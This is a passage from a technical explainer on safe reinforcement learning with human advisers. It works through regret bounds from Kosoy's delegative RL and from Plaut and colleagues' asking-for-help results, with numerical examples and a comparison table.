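1/(1 − γ) = 532 / 0.1⁴ ≈ 5.3 million steps.

At about 8,500 steps it falls below 0.5, which is roughly what the agent would lose without an adviser. The actual regret is zero for every γ.

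Even C = 1 is optimistic. For a horizon of 5.3 million steps, the recommended settings are η = 0.025 and H = 40, and the theorem's four terms are 0.05, 0.025, 0.014 and 0.05. Their sum, 0.14, bounds the average regret over the two environments, which allows regret of up to 0.28 in one of them. The corollary's regret bound is smaller with C = 1 because that value leaves out factors that C has to absorb.

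### A short list and a perfect adviser

The required horizon grows like N⁶ ln N, where N is the number of hypotheses. With the other values unchanged, it is about 2.8 × 10¹¹ steps for ten hypotheses and 5.5 × 10¹⁷ for a hundred. Each hypothesis pairs an environment with an adviser, so ten possible environments and ten possible advisers make a hundred hypotheses. If the guarantee only has to hold on average over the prior, a hundred hypotheses require 5.5 billion steps. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them to future work.

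The list must also contain the true environment together with the true adviser. If it doesn't, the agent may observe something that every remaining hypothesis rules out, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* extends an earlier form of the result to countably many hypotheses. Regret then vanishes as γ approaches 1, but without a common rate, and the truth must still be on the list.

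The designer must also know γ in advance, since η and H depend on it. With the heaven-and-hell constants, the formula for η gives 0.38 at γ = 0.99. In the safe-or-risky example, an agent with this setting would discard the favorable hypothesis after seeing the adviser play safe twice. Discarding it that early could be reasonable if only the next few hundred steps mattered. But raising γ later doesn't bring back a discarded hypothesis, so one can't simply raise γ in phases, the way one can with continuing PSRL.

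The strictest assumption is that the adviser never makes a fatal mistake. Suppose that in the heaven and hell example, the adviser picks the wrong action once in a billion times, and the agent's hypotheses account for this. Both actions then have positive probability under both hypotheses, so both pass the test. The agent never delegates in s_0 and ends up in hell half the time, although its adviser is almost perfect. Here it would help to delegate whenever an action's probability under some hypothesis is below a threshold, rather than only when it is zero. The threshold would have to be between the adviser's error rate and ε.

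*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* acknowledges that the condition is unrealistic for human advisers, since it requires them to already be able to avoid every catastrophe. The post partly relaxes the condition by allowing corrupt states, in which neither the adviser nor the reward signal is reliable, as long as the adviser never leads the agent into one from an uncorrupted state. The agent then treats corrupt states as traps. *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, mentions another variant in which the agent can mitigate catastrophes that the adviser couldn't mitigate alone. Neither extension is part of the 2019 theorem.

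### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use a prior, because computing a posterior is often infeasible in complex environments. At each step, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The agent never observes rewards. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

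This total regret must approach zero as T grows, because a small average risk is not enough. An agent with a 1% risk of dying at each of 10,000 steps would almost certainly not survive.

The agent decides when to ask the mentor by relying on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the agent takes the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, instead of the mentor's action for x, the payoff changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. The agent can therefore reuse what it learned from the mentor in similar situations, and only has to notice when a situation is unfamiliar.

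Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is sublinear in T, the worst-case regret approaches 1. Their proof splits the input range from 0 to 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the others.

If an agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, with 10,000 sections and L = 1, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1/40,000. Its probability of survival is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

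The positive result therefore restricts the mentor's policy to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Policies that switch from one action to the other at some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. If the class has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region, the regret and the rate of questions approach zero. The same holds for arbitrary inputs if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure based on how many prediction errors an adversary can force.

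### From survival to reward

Inputs in this model don't have to come from an MDP, and the agent's only aim is to survive. Plaut and colleagues left the extension to MDPs with traps as an open problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, whose result the first section described, solves it under similar assumptions. Its algorithm keeps a weighted vote among candidate policies and asks on two occasions:

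- at random, about k times in T steps, to correct the weights,
- whenever no earlier question in which the mentor took the proposed action came from a state within a certain distance of the present one.

Suppose one number describes each state and T is a million. The recommended settings are k = T^(3/4) ≈ 31,600 and a distance of T^(−1/2) = 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent's action differs from the mentor's about T/k ≈ 32 times. Each difference occurs in a familiar situation and changes the probabilities of the next state by at most 0.001L. For L = 1, these changes total at most about 0.032. Even if their effects were permanent and eliminated all later reward, the agent would lose only about 0.032 × 10⁶ = 32,000 points on average.

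The proof turns this into a bound by splitting the regret into two parts. The first compares the rewards the mentor would get in its own states with those it would get in the agent's states. This part includes the reward lost to traps, such as when the agent is in hell while the mentor is in heaven. The second compares the mentor's and the agent's actions in the states the agent reaches.

With n numbers describing each state, the regret is of order

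T^( (2n + 1) / (2n + 2) ),

up to constants and logarithms, and the number of questions grows at the same rate. For n = 1 the exponent is 3/4, the same as the power of the effective horizon in Kosoy's theorem. For n = 10 it is about 0.95, and at a million steps the formula gives 53% of T. Bringing this down to 10% would take 10²² steps. The exponent reflects how many questions it takes to cover a space of n dimensions.

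The two theorems protect against traps in different ways, and they also promise different things.

| | Kosoy | *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* |
|---|---|---|
| Regret compared with | the optimal policy | the mentor's policy |
| Time | discounted, no end | T steps, undiscounted |
| States | finitely many | possibly infinitely many |
| The agent knows | the rewards and a finite list containing the truth | a policy class containing the mentor's, and distances between states |
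| The helper | never fatal, optimal with probability above ε | follows a fixed policy, good or bad |

The choice of benchmark matters most when the helper is mediocre. Suppose a mentor always pulls a lever that gives no reward. An agent that copies the mentor has zero regret by the second definition, even though it gets no reward. Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this mentor, but it does cover an adviser who pulls the good lever 30% of the time, and its agent learns to pull that lever every time. But the later theorem doesn't assume that the mentor is safe, so an occasionally reckless mentor lowers the benchmark without invalidating the bound.

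*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. Building the set of candidate policies takes a lot of computation, and measuring distances exactly amounts to recognizing every unfamiliar situation without error, which remains an open problem. A 2019 method by Maillard and colleagues also uses help without Bayesian inference, through trial runs from the current state. But according to Plaut and colleagues, its regret bound and number of trial runs are both linear in T in the worst case.

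All of these methods need a helper who is available when the agent asks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent without one. The agent faces a two-action bandit whose rewards depend on an observed situation and have no lower limit, so a single choice can do irreparable damage. To avoid this, it abstains when the risk is too great.
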